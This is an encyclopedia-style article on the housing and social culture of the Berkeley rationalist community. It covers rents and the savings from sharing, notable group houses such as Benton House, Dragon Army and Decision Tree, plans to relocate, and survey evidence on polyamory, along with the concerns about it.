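# Group houses and everyday culture of the Berkeley rationalist community

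## The community, the cost of housing and the first shared houses, 2009 to 2016

The rationalist community is a social movement that grew up around LessWrong, an online forum that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, and a few related blogs. Its members want to reason better, by which they mean holding truer beliefs and getting better at reaching their goals. Many also fear that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Since about 2009, many members in the San Francisco Bay Area, especially Berkeley, have lived in group houses, where unrelated adults have their own bedrooms, share common rooms and agree on some rules. High rents are a major reason for this, but not the only one.

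Nobody keeps a list of the community's members, and members disagree about who belongs. The organisers of a 2017 housing appeal put the Bay Area scene at a few hundred people. On LessWrong's page about the region, one member mentions "hundreds of like-minded people" there. Both are insiders' impressions rather than counts, but they roughly agree.

Several organisations gave people a reason to move to the Bay Area. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI safety (preventing AI systems from causing serious harm), moved there in February 2005, when it was named the Singularity Institute. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, finished its move from New York to San Francisco in 2013. 80,000 Hours, which researches which careers have the most social impact, arrived in 2016 and left for Britain in 2019. GiveWell and 80,000 Hours belong to effective altruism (EA),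 a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good.

Berkeley's EA and rationalist circles overlap heavily and have often met in the same places. In *Reflections on Berkeley REACH*, the organiser of a weekly EA meetup recalls holding the first few sessions in the office of the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on clear thinking. The gate, door or lift might be locked when guests arrived, so the organiser looked for another venue and found the ground floor of Event Horizon, a rationalist group house. The first international EA summit, in 2013, also met in a group house. According to *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno Religion* (2025), Engaged Dharma's repost of a New York Times article, the house was in Oakland and served as the live-in headquarters of Leverage Research, a start-up with close ties to the rationalists.

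Members have argued since about 2016 over whether newcomers should move to the Bay Area. One comment collected on LessWrong calls the move one of the best things a person can do about risks to humanity's survival. Another describes a winter gathering where the theme turned out to be that people kept arriving for a community and finding everyone "lonely and sad". Those who did move wanted particular jobs and friends that they could not find in a cheaper city.

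### Rents in Berkeley and Oakland

The Bay Area has long added well-paid jobs faster than homes. MTC (2017), the regional planning agency, found that in boom years advertised rents rise fastest near the main job centres, and that since 1994 they had risen faster in Oakland than in any other large city in the region. In the post *I Want To Live In A Baugruppe*, Alicorn (2017), a group-house resident who writes under that pseudonym, listed zoning and the difficulty of new construction among the obstacles to a building made for friends to live in. Alicorn still thought the Bay Area was the only viable place for one, because no other region had enough rationalists.

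The law also puts new arrivals at a disadvantage. Berkeley limits yearly rent increases for sitting tenants in rent-stabilised homes, but a 1995 state law, the Costa-Hawkins Act, lets landlords reset the rent to the market rate when a home falls vacant (Williams and Eberhart 2026, *Market Medians*). Berkeley's rent board records the starting rent of each new tenancy. The table's medians for 2010 and 2017 come from an earlier *Market Medians* memo (Bursell and Fabish 2020), and those for 2025 come from Williams and Eberhart. The last two columns are calculated by division and subtraction.

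| Year of new tenancy | One-bedroom | Three-bedroom | One room of three | Monthly saving over a one-bedroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $1,225 | $2,395 | $798 | $427 (35%) |
| 2017 | $2,027 | $3,900 | $1,300 | $727 (36%) |
| 2025 | $2,280 | $4,095 | $1,365 | $915 (40%) |

One-bedroom rents rose by about two thirds between 2010 and 2017, mostly in the four years after 2012. Over the next eight years they rose only 12%, much less than general prices. The proportion of rent a person saved by sharing a home hardly changed between 2010 and 2017, but as rents rose, the annual saving grew from about $5,100 to about $8,700.

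Brown, Bursell and Fabish (2021) note in *Market Medians* that these figures cover only rent-stabilised homes, so they may miss many of the detached houses that groups like to rent. The Berkeley Rent Stabilization Board says on its *Data & Reports* page that staff are reviewing some of the 2025 figures for accuracy.

Rent growth in Berkeley slowed after 2017, and by May 2025 rents had fallen to near their 2018 level after a burst of building, according to The Real Deal's *Berkeley rents plunge to near 2018 levels* (2025). Local landlords blamed the new supply. Carolina Reid, a professor at UC Berkeley, pointed out that rents were softening across the region, including in cities that had built much less. Leah Simon-Weisberg, a former chair of the rent board, thought rents had reached the most that people could pay, but the city's median income rose by more than 20% between 2018 and 2023, which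 counts against that explanation.

In 2026 rents began rising again, driven in San Francisco by AI money. *San Francisco Rents Spike 22% in a Year* (Maglione, 2026) described tenants paying cash up front and buyers offering AI company stock for houses. AI companies leased 2.5 million square feet of office space in the city in a single year, according to Bay Area Metro's *AI heats up Bay Area rental market*. The median one-bedroom rent reached $4,060 in June, according to REjournals' *Renewed growth in apartment rents but not everywhere*. *Bay Area Rent Prices* (Simonetti, 2026) reported that in October San Francisco still had the fastest rent growth of the 100 largest US cities.

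Rents rose much less across the bay. REjournals reported a 6.2% increase in Oakland over the year to June. In August a one-bedroom there cost about $2,000, half the San Francisco price, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *AI wealth ignites San Francisco home prices while Oakland stagnates* (2026). The average asking rent for East Bay flats of all sizes was $2,570 in July, up 4.0%, and CoStar's *East Bay apartment rent growth accelerates in July as renter demand strengthens* (2026) attributed the increase to fuller buildings and less new supply. Some of the demand may well have come from people priced out of San Francisco, but these figures don't establish it.

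### What sharing saves

In the summer of 2017 the organisers of a planned rationalist neighbourhood around Ward Street in Berkeley offered several houses to other members. One had five bedrooms for about $5,500 a month, another had four for about $4,200, and a third had three for about $3,100, or about $1,030 to $1,100 a room. The median new one-bedroom flat in Berkeley rented for $2,027 a month that year, so a person who took a room instead saved about $930 to $990 a month, close to half the rent.

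The example makes sharing look cheaper than it usually was, because the organisers admitted that the houses were old and not especially well maintained, and the three-bedroom house was $800 below the median for its size. Another advertisement, preserved on LessWrong, offered three bedrooms and one bathroom on Ward Street for $4,100, or $1,367 a room. A tenant there would have saved about $660 a month compared with the flat in the first example. A fairer estimate is that sharing saved a third to a half of the rent in 2017.

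The latest official medians give similar results. A room costs $1,365 a month in a three-bedroom home renting for $4,095, about $1,420 in a four-bedroom at $5,678, and about $1,400 in a five-bedroom at $6,998. A one-bedroom rents for $2,280, so sharing saves $860 to $915 a month, or roughly 40%. The medians for larger homes rest on few cases, as landlords registered only 59 new four-bedroom tenancies in 2025. Renting alone in Oakland cost about $2,000 a month in August 2026, and compared with that, sharing in Berkeley saves about $600. A Berkeley room costs about a third as much as renting alone in San Francisco.

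A group that stays in a rent-stabilised home pays even less. According to Williams and Eberhart, the median legal maximum rent for four-bedroom tenancies that began between 2011 and 2015 is now $3,645. That is $911 a room, about $500 less than a group pays on a new lease. A group that breaks up and starts again elsewhere loses this saving and goes back to the market price.

### Benton House

The first rationalist group house was Benton House in Santa Clara, at the southern end of the bay, where the Singularity Institute ran its Visiting Fellows Program. According to Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, its aim was to recruit talented young rationalists; it was not set up to save on rent. The institute also held open LessWrong meetups there, including one for Yudkowsky's birthday in September 2010, although Brennan says Yudkowsky himself stayed out of this and later community-building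 efforts. That autumn the institute announced that it would move at the end of November to a larger, more permanent place in Berkeley.

Alicorn remembered the house as a proof of concept for "20 rationalists living together", with bunk beds and several residents' cars that the others could borrow more or less at will. Alicorn wanted any future building to keep the shared cars but have fewer bunk beds.

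Former residents who spoke to Brennan mostly recalled practical things. One learned to drive and got a first programming job. The household played a rationalist version of the quiz show Family Feud and calibration games, in which players practise matching their confidence to how often they are right. Another resident wrote LessWrong posts, started a novel, helped someone immigrate and once scrambled about thirty eggs in a wok.

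One man had come to the house depressed, lonely and out of work. He told Brennan that his mood and productivity improved sharply there because he believed that the future of the universe depended in some small part on his getting out of bed and learning to program. He also said that "you burn out on it eventually".

Brennan classes Benton House as a high-demand group, one that asks for a large share of its members' time, loyalty and private life, but considers it one of those that turned out basically functional. Brennan attributes this to its residents working on things outside themselves, such as code and driving lessons, while the groups that went wrong spent their days on marathon conversations about one another's psychology. The explanation is plausible and fits what people told Brennan about their ordinary days. But it rests on a small number of interviews, conducted many years later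 by a writer who belongs to the community and knows some of the interviewees socially. People who left Benton House worse off may also have been harder to find.

People also disagree about whether the early generosity lasted. One of Brennan's interviewees thought the first rationalists had helped struggling newcomers become independent and then, once they were doing well themselves, "pulled the ladder up behind them". Brennan was not sure, and thought the community still supports many people and fails many others.

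### The usual house, and those who would rather live alone

Most of the houses that followed were much smaller, and friends set them up without an institute's support. In 2017 a Bay Area member, commenting under Alicorn's post, described the usual arrangement as three to five rationalists in their twenties or early thirties who share the common rooms but have their own bedrooms or share one only with a partner. Alicorn's own house had four bedrooms, and Alicorn's spouse could cover the whole rent, so the couple chose housemates for their company or their help with the children, regardless of income. Sometimes a group took over a building one flat at a time. Commenters believed this had happened at Godric's Hollow, a block of four flats whose landlord knew some of the tenants and liked Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction.

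The member who described the usual house attributed the arrangement partly to rent and partly to age, since many non-rationalist friends of the same generation lived the same way. Group living is common across San Francisco's technology scene. A researcher in Asterisk's *Better Living Through Group Chemistry* says group houses play "a pretty key role" in how people there form useful connections.

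Alicorn had opened the post by stating that rationalists like to live in group houses, and several readers objected. One preferred living alone, knew other rationalists who did too, and called the matter "entirely orthogonal to rationalism". Another lived in the Bay Area and knew many rationalists there, but could think of only two who shared homes, neither of whom had picked housemates for their philosophy. This reader thought it somewhat cultish to seek out a house where everyone came from one community, and valued the company of people with different beliefs.

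The defenders conceded most of the argument. One reply attributed the habit to "founder effects", meaning that the people who happened to start the local scene liked living together and later arrivals took up the custom. Another distinguished readers of rationalist blogs, whose housing nobody in the thread knew much about, from a particular circle of friends in the Bay Area and New York who did tend to share houses. Nobody offered a count, and two Bay Area members with different acquaintances could both have been reporting accurately.

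The objectors seem to be right about the philosophy. Nothing in the study of probability or bias implies that people should share a home, and rents were high enough to push people of any outlook into doing so. But high rents explain only why people took housemates, not why they wanted to live with other rationalists. Benton House supports the founder-effects reply on this point, because an organisation had housed its recruits together there before most of the rent increase had happened.

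## Planned neighbourhoods, house rules and break-ups, 2015 to 2021

In 2015 Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, tried to create an unusually good group house by listing the people she most wanted to live with and inviting them to start one together. After some "algorithmic and experimental shenanigans", this led to The Bailey, on Ward Street in Berkeley. Two years later, in an advertisement for new neighbours, Grace described a house with a dog, many whiteboards and a confusing internal currency, where someone was always around to talk to and busy people often stopped to eat together. The advertisement probably leaves out the duller parts of life there.

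Grace's ideal was a group of private homes around a common place, where one person would mow all the lawns and everyone would share one excellent washing machine instead of having five bad ones. By the summer of 2017 four rationalist houses had ended up on Ward Street, and Grace and others decided to make the area a centre of the community. That summer they advertised four more houses, which all belonged to one landlord and had 19 or 20 bedrooms in total. Groups could take a whole house, and Grace offered to match up people who came alone. Readers of Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander's blog, could apply even if they knew nobody in Berkeley.

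It is unclear how many of those rooms rationalists took, but the community did not gather on one street. In *Location discussion takeaways* (2020), a member who writes as mingyuan and worked for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) at the time counted about 30 rationalist group houses in Berkeley before the pandemic. Even if all four extra houses had filled, the Ward Street cluster would have made up only about a quarter of that total.

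### The baugruppe that parents wanted

In a 2017 post, Alicorn pointed out that a few departures could undo any neighbourhood planned like Ward Street, because no friendly owner controls the houses. Alicorn wanted a baugruppe instead, which in this community means a building where friends live in private flats. Each building would house ten to twenty adults, and Alicorn thought there was enough demand for one in the East Bay and another in the South Bay.

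The main reason was children. If Alicorn's family had three children and gave each a bedroom, their four-bedroom house would have no room for housemates within a few years. Housemates were most useful to parents at that stage, because a friend ten minutes' drive away can't watch a toddler while its parent goes to the bathroom. Some friends Alicorn wanted nearby also didn't want to live with a small child. Separate flats in one building would suit both the parents and these friends.

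Readers liked the idea but found many problems with it. One had tried about a decade earlier to start a cohousing community, in which people build or buy private homes around shared facilities. This reader said American projects usually sell flats outright, sell shares in a co-operative that owns the building, or consist of separate houses. The last option takes great luck in a major city. Shares are hard to finance because few banks outside New York lend against them, usually on terrible terms. A rich benefactor could buy the building and rent out the flats, but the residents would gain nothing from rising property values.

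Selling flats outright raised a legal problem. The same reader said the Fair Housing Act, a 1960s federal law against housing discrimination, made it illegal to insist that buyers be rationalists. Someone else replied, correctly, that the Act protects particular classes of people and non-rationalists aren't one of them. But the plan could still break the law, because the Act covers religion and families with children, and a group that selects neighbours for their beliefs and their attitude to toddlers could easily discriminate on both grounds. People choosing a housemate for a single shared home have much more freedom. One commenter sensibly suggested paying a lawyer, since landlords had spent decades looking for ways around the Act.

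Money and commitment were just as difficult. A reader who had looked at prices found that larger buildings cost less per bedroom, but thought a plan that needed eight investors for eight flats would collapse as soon as somebody's life changed, and that three stable couples would have to pay for the whole building. Another reader, summarising a book on starting ecological communities, warned that most supporters change their minds when the time comes to pay. One parent had seen a milder form of this when friends promised to stay close after the children arrived and only some did. Others worried about abuse in a building where many adults have access to children, although they argued over the statistics.

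Alicorn also admitted not knowing how to build such a place, and suspected that readers didn't either. One reader quoted that line and replied "Hi," apparently meaning that they did know. A commenter named a specialist developer in Portland. But in 2020, when mingyuan opened a debate about leaving Berkeley in *The rationalist community's location problem*, a commenter still listed a baugruppe among the things a new location might finally make possible.

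### Why most houses rent

Most rationalist group houses are rented. Someone who has lived in several explained on LessWrong that few residents can afford to buy, because most are young and live in expensive cities. Many also don't stay long. Some leave when they find a partner or discover that they are more introverted than they thought, and others only wanted a ready-made social circle while they studied or worked in the city.

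This resident and a friend had once tried to buy a house together and rent out the spare rooms. The house had to meet both people's needs. They also learned that co-owners who aren't married need a careful contract and a competent lawyer. Most of the houses they saw had many problems, and permits for alterations were slow and unpredictable. They came close to making an offer on a couple of houses before the friend accepted a job in another city. If the job offer had come a few months later, they might have owned a house that one of them no longer lived near.

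Buying works better when one household can afford it alone. A commenter under Alicorn's post had bought a six-bedroom house with her husband and rented out the rooms they didn't need. None of their housemates would have bought a share, because they didn't know how long they would stay. The building was already divided into two flats, so if the couple no longer wanted housemates, they could rent one flat to anybody.

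### Choosing housemates and keeping order

A shared lease makes a bad choice of housemate hard to undo, so some houses try people out first. One resident, commenting on *Group house norms really do seem toxic to many people* (2021), described a two-month trial, after which everyone in the house votes on the newcomer. The house offers a permanent place only if the score is high enough. Another commenter would select for similar habits and standards of cleanliness, and thought that even near-strangers could live together happily if they matched well enough.

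Residents quarrel mostly about noise, dirt, showers and things left in common rooms, as in any shared house. They also quarrel about politics and how much people wear in the common rooms. A former fraternity member recommended a weekly meeting and a board to hear complaints, with extra chores or fines for offenders, but few rationalist residents describe anything so formal. The hosts at one Bay Area house, who often let people in trouble sleep on the couch, relied on firm personal limits. They offered food, a place to sleep for a few months and only as much emotional support as they could comfortably give. A commenter who knew the house could name at least four people who left much better off, and nobody who left worse off.

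### Dragon Army

The most ambitious attempt at house rules was Dragon Army, a group house that Duncan Sabien of the Center for Applied Rationality ran in Berkeley for six months from the autumn of 2017. Sabien thought ordinary group houses left their residents lonely and achieved too little as groups. His charter proposed a house with a commander, high standards and an "up-or-out" rule that required members to keep improving or leave. He named it after a squad of child soldiers in the novel *Ender's Game* and jokingly called it the "fascist/authoritarian take" on rationalist housing. He cared most about residents' commitments to finish every experiment they began and to spend about 20 hours a week in the same physical space as their housemates.

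Many readers were alarmed. Scott Alexander, after changing his mind more than once, called the house "a very bad idea". The more useful objections were practical. One critic pointed out that anyone the group expelled could lose their friends and still owe rent until they found a replacement. Another wanted an outside adviser with the power to call a meeting away from the house, with a lawyer or doctor present if needed. A reader who had lived in a monastery predicted that people who wanted time alone would say they were ill, as the monks had. Others doubted anyone with a job could find the time.

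In *Dragon Army Retrospective*, the house's founder, Duncan (2018), gave the project a B− compared with an ordinary rationalist house and a D− compared with the charter's vision. He gave himself a D. For about the first six weeks, the residents exercised together three times a week, and everyone who was well and in town turned up. The group then declared the exercise a success and moved on to other experiments, which he later considered a mistake. Nobody ever checked whether residents were doing their 20 hours. The standard penalty for letting others down was push-ups and a $5 donation, and he saw few stronger options except expulsion. One success was "effort exchange", in which two residents spent about half an hour working for a third, who then did the same for each of them. It gradually became a way of getting the housework done.

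Duncan used a version of the stag hunt, a problem from game theory, to explain the trouble. Ten hunters each choose to hunt a stag or a rabbit, and share whatever they catch. A hunter loses 5 points by joining the stag hunt, and a stag is worth 100, but it escapes if even one person goes after a rabbit. A hunter who goes after a rabbit loses 1 point and brings in 3.

| What the ten hunters choose | Total cost | Total catch | Net result for the group |
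|---|---|---|---|
| All hunt the stag | 50 | 100 | +50 |
| Nine hunt the stag, one a rabbit | 46 | 3 | −43 |
| All hunt rabbits | 10 | 30 | +20 |

Hunting the stag has the best outcome, but it only makes sense for people who are almost certain that the others will join in. A resident gave the example of someone who cancels an important engagement to be on time for a house event, then finds that others are late or absent. After a few such evenings, keeping one's own plans looks wiser. One reader objected that most housework doesn't fit the model, because one person cleaning the sink alone still leaves it a bit cleaner for everyone.

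Duncan concluded that he should have given more orders and been stricter about who joined. A commenter replied with a better explanation, that the commander had no real power. A drill sergeant can end a recruit's career, but Dragon Army's residents paid rent and could stay on as ordinary housemates if they stopped obeying. One resident called this account of the lease roughly correct, though not everyone had signed it or paid much, and added that the others would probably have deferred to Duncan over an expulsion. Weak authority would explain both the token penalties and the reluctance to give orders, and giving more orders might only have made that weakness obvious sooner.

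Nobody reported the abuse that some critics had predicted, but six months in one house is only mild evidence that the design was safe. One critic visited, met residents who could stand up to strong personalities, and stopped thinking the house dangerous. Duncan conceded that members should have had an easy way out, perhaps through an agreement with the group house Event Horizon. The same resident judged Dragon Army 10 to 30% better than a house the same people would have formed without the structure, but "basically a failure" by the standards of its charter. Many residents then moved out, and those who stayed planned a more relaxed house without the chain of command.

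### A budget for infection

During the pandemic, no house could leave precautions to personal taste, since one person's evening out could infect everyone. Six people in a San Francisco house, some of them polyamorous, built a risk calculator and gave each other a weekly budget of points, according to Longreads' summary of a Wired report. The house was called Ibasho, and its residents measured risk in microCOVIDs, each a one-in-a-million chance of catching the disease.

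On that scale, a person who accepts a 1% chance of infection over a year has an allowance of 10,000 points, or about 200 a week. The score for meeting someone is the chance that they are infectious multiplied by the chance of catching the virus from an infectious person. Suppose that one person in 1,000 is infectious and that dinner with an infectious person carries a 10% risk. The dinner then uses 100 points, half the week's allowance. Two such dinners would use it up, but the housemates wouldn't need to argue over whether dinner was "safe". First dates were harder because they required a separate estimate of how risky that person was.

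Other San Francisco houses wrote rules instead. Kaleidoscope, an intentional community of eight adults in the Mission district, published a protocol that drew on Ibasho's and on one that another house had adapted from the company Coinbase. The Bold Italic reported that the document was 13 pages long and that the housemates also adjusted rents to what each could pay. A resident still said they had "literally never seen this much conflict in seven years". At 20Mission, another shared building, management put occupancy at only about 75%. Neither was a rationalist house, so the strain was not unique to rationalists.

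### Decision Tree

In early 2021, when people were thinking of returning to Berkeley, a former group house resident who writes as deluks published *Group house norms really do seem toxic to many people*. Deluks had spent about a year at Decision Tree, an eight-bedroom house in North Oakland with a great deal of conflict, and admitted being combative there and regretting much of it. Before that, deluks had spent about two years in a four-person flat in New York that hosted the local rationalist meetup, and had a good reputation there. Deluks warned that a crowded house can make a reasonable person behave badly, especially when money is short. Empty rooms make the rent harder to cover, so the residents become less choosy about who moves in.

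Several people replied that Decision Tree was a poor guide to other houses, and one got the organisers' permission to explain why. Decision Tree grew out of the house with the couch. Because that house could help only one person at a time, the hosts used a benefactor's money to set up a house for people who needed a fresh start, with subsidised rent and some residents there to support the others. Most residents of Decision Tree were struggling, whereas the original house had one struggling guest among people who were coping well. Those who recovered fastest were the first to leave, while others couldn't afford to move out even when they couldn't stand their housemates.

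This explains a lot, and another former resident's experience supports it. They found Decision Tree "awful" but had good experiences in several other rationalist houses in the Bay Area and New York. A third stayed for a month, enjoyed it, and noticed no dispute more serious than one over an unclaimed item in the fridge. Lockdown made things harder everywhere. A member of a different house said it was a good place to live until nine people spent most of a year shut in together. By this person's account, very few Berkeley houses came through lockdown with everyone still living there and on good terms. Even so, deluks's advice about money and about checking a house's culture first also applies to ordinary shared houses.

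### Do half of the houses end in conflict?

In a LessWrong discussion about buying and renting, a member strongly disputed the claim that half of rationalist group houses fall apart through conflict, and could think of only one public story of a house ending badly, Decision Tree. The member said that after a conflict, one person usually moved out and the house carried on. Plenty of other houses, the member added, had closed amicably because young single people's lives change.

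No one has counted how many group houses end in conflict, but the claim that half do can be roughly checked. Before the pandemic, mingyuan knew of about 38 group houses in Berkeley and San Francisco, so half would mean around 19 bitter endings among those alone. Public accounts describe far fewer, but people who have fallen out with their friends seldom publish the details, and deluks knew of houses that had lasted only months and of some that had gone worse than Decision Tree. The answer also depends on whether a split over COVID precautions counts as "conflict". By September 2020, most of the houses mingyuan knew had moved or dissolved, which is good evidence that group houses are fragile but not that half of them end in a fight.

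### Whether to leave Berkeley

In *The rationalist community's location problem*, mingyuan asked whether the community should return to Berkeley at all. Members had complained about Berkeley since the first of them settled there, but had never agreed on anywhere else. Moving was now easier, at least for a while, because leases had ended and friends had scattered.

People who argued for leaving the Bay Area cited rent, crime, wildfires and the political climate. One member found local politics so uniform that only other rationalists felt safe to talk to. Scott Alexander agreed that the area was a terrible place to live in many ways, but argued that it was much easier to attract a top programmer there than to Montevideo or Blackpool. One commenter thought software engineers who moved to Berlin would earn about 30% of their former salaries, while a room in a Berkeley group house cost only around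 $12,000 a year, so cheaper housing couldn't make up the difference. Many American towns also forbid unrelated adults to share a home, which would have ruled out group houses there.

In November mingyuan recommended staying in the Bay Area. *Location discussion takeaways* estimated the community there at 400 people or more, assuming that about half of them lived in group houses, with five people to a house. With those assumptions, the 38 houses give a total of 380. The organisers of the 2019 winter solstice gathering had sold nearly 300 tickets. The bigger worry was that people wouldn't follow if others moved away. MIRI was considering rural New Hampshire, and when mingyuan's household went through all the rationalists they knew, they could think of five who might go too. The recommendation carries some weight because mingyuan disliked living in the Bay Area and would have magically moved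 everyone to Oxford if possible.

MIRI kept looking for a new location. *MIRI location optimization (and related topics) discussion* (2021) announced that the institute would move "with high probability", preferably to a wooded campus of at least 20 acres within driving distance of a city. After searching for hundreds of hours, it favoured sites near Bellingham, in Washington State, and Peekskill, north of New York City. Readers warned that researchers' partners would struggle to find work in such places. In June 2021 MIRI decided to stay because it had become less sure of its research strategy and didn't want to pay for a move based on guesses about its future needs. Bellingham also seemed isolated, and dark in winter, and Peekskill had some of the highest rates of Lyme disease in the country.

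Some people left on their own. One independent researcher moved to Las Vegas and got a flat 50% larger for roughly half the rent. Two AI safety researchers in Reno offered a room for $400 a month, less than half the price of one in Berkeley. It was still empty in September 2021, though they hadn't tried very hard to fill it. The team behind LessWrong had opened a new shared office in Berkeley that August.

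## Polyamory and public dating documents, 2010 to 2026

Dating gave some members another reason to live near Berkeley. In 2011 Alicorn wrote a LessWrong post listing the benefits of becoming polyamorous, which means having more than one romantic relationship at a time with everyone's consent. One benefit was a comfortable life in the Bay Area, close to many friends.

A LessWrong member writing as WrongBot raised the subject of polyamory in a June 2010 post, *Unknown knowns*. WrongBot thought most people are monogamous because everyone around them is, just as most twelfth-century Europeans believed in God because everyone around them did. WrongBot had never questioned monogamy until the age of eighteen, when a date mentioned having two boyfriends. WrongBot asked readers to spend five minutes thinking about why monogamy suited them better than the alternatives, but allowed that it might be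 the best choice for most people.

One reader objected that love deepens with time spent together, so a second partner takes something from the first. Another replied that few couples want to spend every hour together, and that someone who often travels to Moscow for work could see a partner there without taking any time from the one at home. Alicorn was sceptical at this stage, because polyamory seemed to need more negotiation and rules and to create more chances for drama, which would make the relationships less likely to last.

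Alicorn's mind changed about a year later for a practical reason. A former partner, who had since become polyamorous, suggested getting back together.

### Reasons and agreements

Alicorn's 2011 post describes a deliberate attempt to become comfortable with polyamory. Alicorn first divided monogamy into separate wishes and checked which of them an open relationship could still satisfy. Alicorn wanted to be somebody's first priority, to marry eventually, to have children only within that marriage, and to be able to ask a partner to stay at home when it mattered. The couple agreed to all of this and set standards for avoiding sexually transmitted infections well in advance. Alicorn's remaining reasons for monogamy were mostly habit, a liking for the look of a self-contained couple, and fear of losing a partner to someone more appealing. Alicorn reasoned that losing a partner to somebody else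 is no worse than losing one to unhappiness, and that insisting on monogamy was unlikely to keep a partner who didn't want it.

Alicorn and the partner had a "primary" relationship, meaning one that came before any others. Some people refuse to rank their partners, while others form a closed group of three or more. Couples may also agree not to date certain people. One polyamorous woman in the Bay Area wrote on the EA Forum that she and her partner don't date each other's close colleagues.

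People who prefer polyamory say that no partner has to meet all of another's needs, and that they can stop worrying about whether a friendship has become too close. Some also enjoy seeing a partner happy with someone else. In *Polyamory Is Boring* (2013), Scott Alexander writes that when he moved to Berkeley, he met so many polyamorous people that it stopped seeming strange. He later said he had become polyamorous because the woman he wanted to date was polyamorous. The people they knew seem to have influenced both him and Alicorn more than any argument about reasoning well.

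A reader of *Polyamory Is Rational* (2019), a post on Jacob Falkovich's blog Putanumonit, explained how polyamory could spread without anyone promoting it. The reader assumed most people could be happy either way. When a monogamous couple breaks up, both are free to try polyamory. When a polyamorous person loses one partner, they often have another they don't want to leave, so they stay polyamorous. Over time, the polyamorous share of the group should grow. Another reader thought the effect weakens with age because wanting children leads some people back to monogamy.

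### How common it is

Nobody has surveyed the Berkeley community about polyamory. The highest estimate appears in the same woman's February 2023 EA Forum post. She had heard that maybe 60% of effective altruists in the Bay Area are polyamorous, and added that most elsewhere are not, apart from small circles in places such as London and Oxford. She knew the local scene well, but the figure is hearsay, and she didn't say who had made the estimate or how.

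LessWrong's own surveys give much lower figures. The 2022 row comes from *2022 Survey Results*.

| Year of LessWrong survey | Responses | Prefer polyamory |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1,195 | 13% |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 15% |
| 2022 | 186 | 16% |
| 2023 | 558 | 17% |

In the last two surveys, 56 to 59% of respondents preferred monogamy and about a quarter were unsure or had no preference. The share preferring monogamy is similar to that among Americans generally. Scientific American cites a 2023 YouGov poll in which 55% of Americans preferred full monogamy and about a third were interested in something else, which includes much more than polyamory.

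LessWrong survey respondents and North Americans also practice non-monogamy at fairly similar rates. At least 5% of North Americans are in a consensually non-monogamous relationship, according to a review cited in UC Davis' *How Can Reducing Stigma for Non-traditional Romantic Relationships Benefit Everyone?* In the 2023 LessWrong survey, 41 of the 543 people who answered the question, or just under 8%, had more than one partner. The measures differ because someone in an open relationship may currently have only one partner.

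Alexander has also surveyed readers of his blogs, Slate Star Codex and its successor, Astral Codex Ten. One comparison in *Highlights From The Comments On Polyamory* includes 555 polyamorous men and 5,268 monogamous men, so just under 10% of these men were polyamorous. Alexander asked which relationship style people "prefer", and in *Polyamory Is Not Polygyny* (2017) he pointed out a possible flaw in this question. Single people may choose monogamy by default, while others may call themselves polyamorous only when they are dating somebody.

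Neither set of surveys can establish the figure for Berkeley. Falkovich didn't know of any LessWrong survey that had asked whether people lived in the Bay Area. Half of the 2023 respondents lived outside the United States, 60% never attended meetups, and only 12% said that meeting other members was a constant part of their daily lives. Alexander's readership is larger still. According to *ACX Survey Results 2025*, 5,975 people responded. Even if all of the roughly 400 people in mingyuan's estimate of the Bay Area community had taken part, they would have made up only about 7% of the sample.

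Polyamory may be more common among people who meet in person. In the 2014 LessWrong survey, 26% of those who had been to a meetup preferred it, compared with 11% of those who hadn't. In a quick Twitter poll Falkovich ran in 2019, 31% of Bay Area respondents were polyamorous, compared with 20% elsewhere. Neither sample was random, and people who follow a polyamorous blogger are more likely than most to be polyamorous. The Berkeley figure is probably well above 17%, but it could be anywhere from a quarter to more than half.

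Falkovich also investigated why rationalists are more often polyamorous than other people. He asked 633 people about six possible explanations, including religion, ethics, tolerance of weirdness and willingness to distrust one's own intuitions. Involvement with the rationalists accounted for 9% of the variation in how much people favoured polyamory, and the six other factors together added another 5%. Three quarters of the most involved respondents were polyamorous, and half of those had picked it up from other rationalists. He concluded that spending time with rationalists at least doubles a person's chance of becoming polyamorous. A single survey can't establish that, because people already inclined to polyamory may also be more inclined to join the community. But his results fit Alexander's account of his own experience in Berkeley.

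### Newcomers, jobs and grants

The most serious criticism concerns newcomers. An EA Forum user called Another Anonymous Account posted comments from a Bay Area woman who had dated non-monogamously before moving there. She found it easy to meet willing partners and thought people felt freer to flirt with someone already in a relationship. But men heavily outnumber women in the community, so young women who move there often get a lot of romantic attention immediately. Even if each man is polite, a woman may have to turn down several in one evening.

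The woman who passed on the 60% estimate described a less visible pressure. The most involved and respected members are more likely to be polyamorous, so a newcomer may feel that joining in is part of belonging. Alicorn's success in overcoming jealousy could mislead people who can't do the same into blaming themselves. A bad partner can exploit this by calling mistreatment normal for polyamory. The woman recommended that people new to polyamory ask a polyamorous friend whom they aren't dating whether something is normal.

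Polyamory also multiplies conflicts of interest. If a grantmaker has two partners, and each of them has one other partner, the grantmaker has a personal connection to four people instead of one, and in a small community any of them might apply for money. People also change jobs quickly, so a harmless date can become a problem when one person starts to manage or fund the other. Some members therefore refuse to date anyone in their own field, or anyone less established in it. Others use a matching site called Reciprocity, which reveals interest only when it is mutual. This prevents unwanted approaches, but not conflicts of interest between people who start dating.

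In February 2023 TIME magazine published accounts from seven women who said they had experienced sexual misconduct in the effective altruism movement, ranging from harassment to assault. Several blamed the culture of the movement, which is mostly male and where work and private life overlap and polyamory is common. The Centre for Effective Altruism's community health team, which handles complaints, replied on the EA Forum that it had already acted on some cases, for example by banning the accused from its events years earlier. It said that in other cases it had offered help and received no answer, and that it hadn't known about some. Later that month the boards of Effective Ventures, the centre's parent organisation, commissioned an outside investigation into one trustee's conduct and the team's response to it.

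The bans suggest that the team found some of the complaints credible. But seven accounts can't show whether misconduct is more common among effective altruists than in other male-dominated fields, or how much polyamory contributed. Powerful men can pursue junior colleagues in monogamous communities too. Polyamory may still make it harder to object, because people can no longer assume that someone with a spouse or partner is unavailable.

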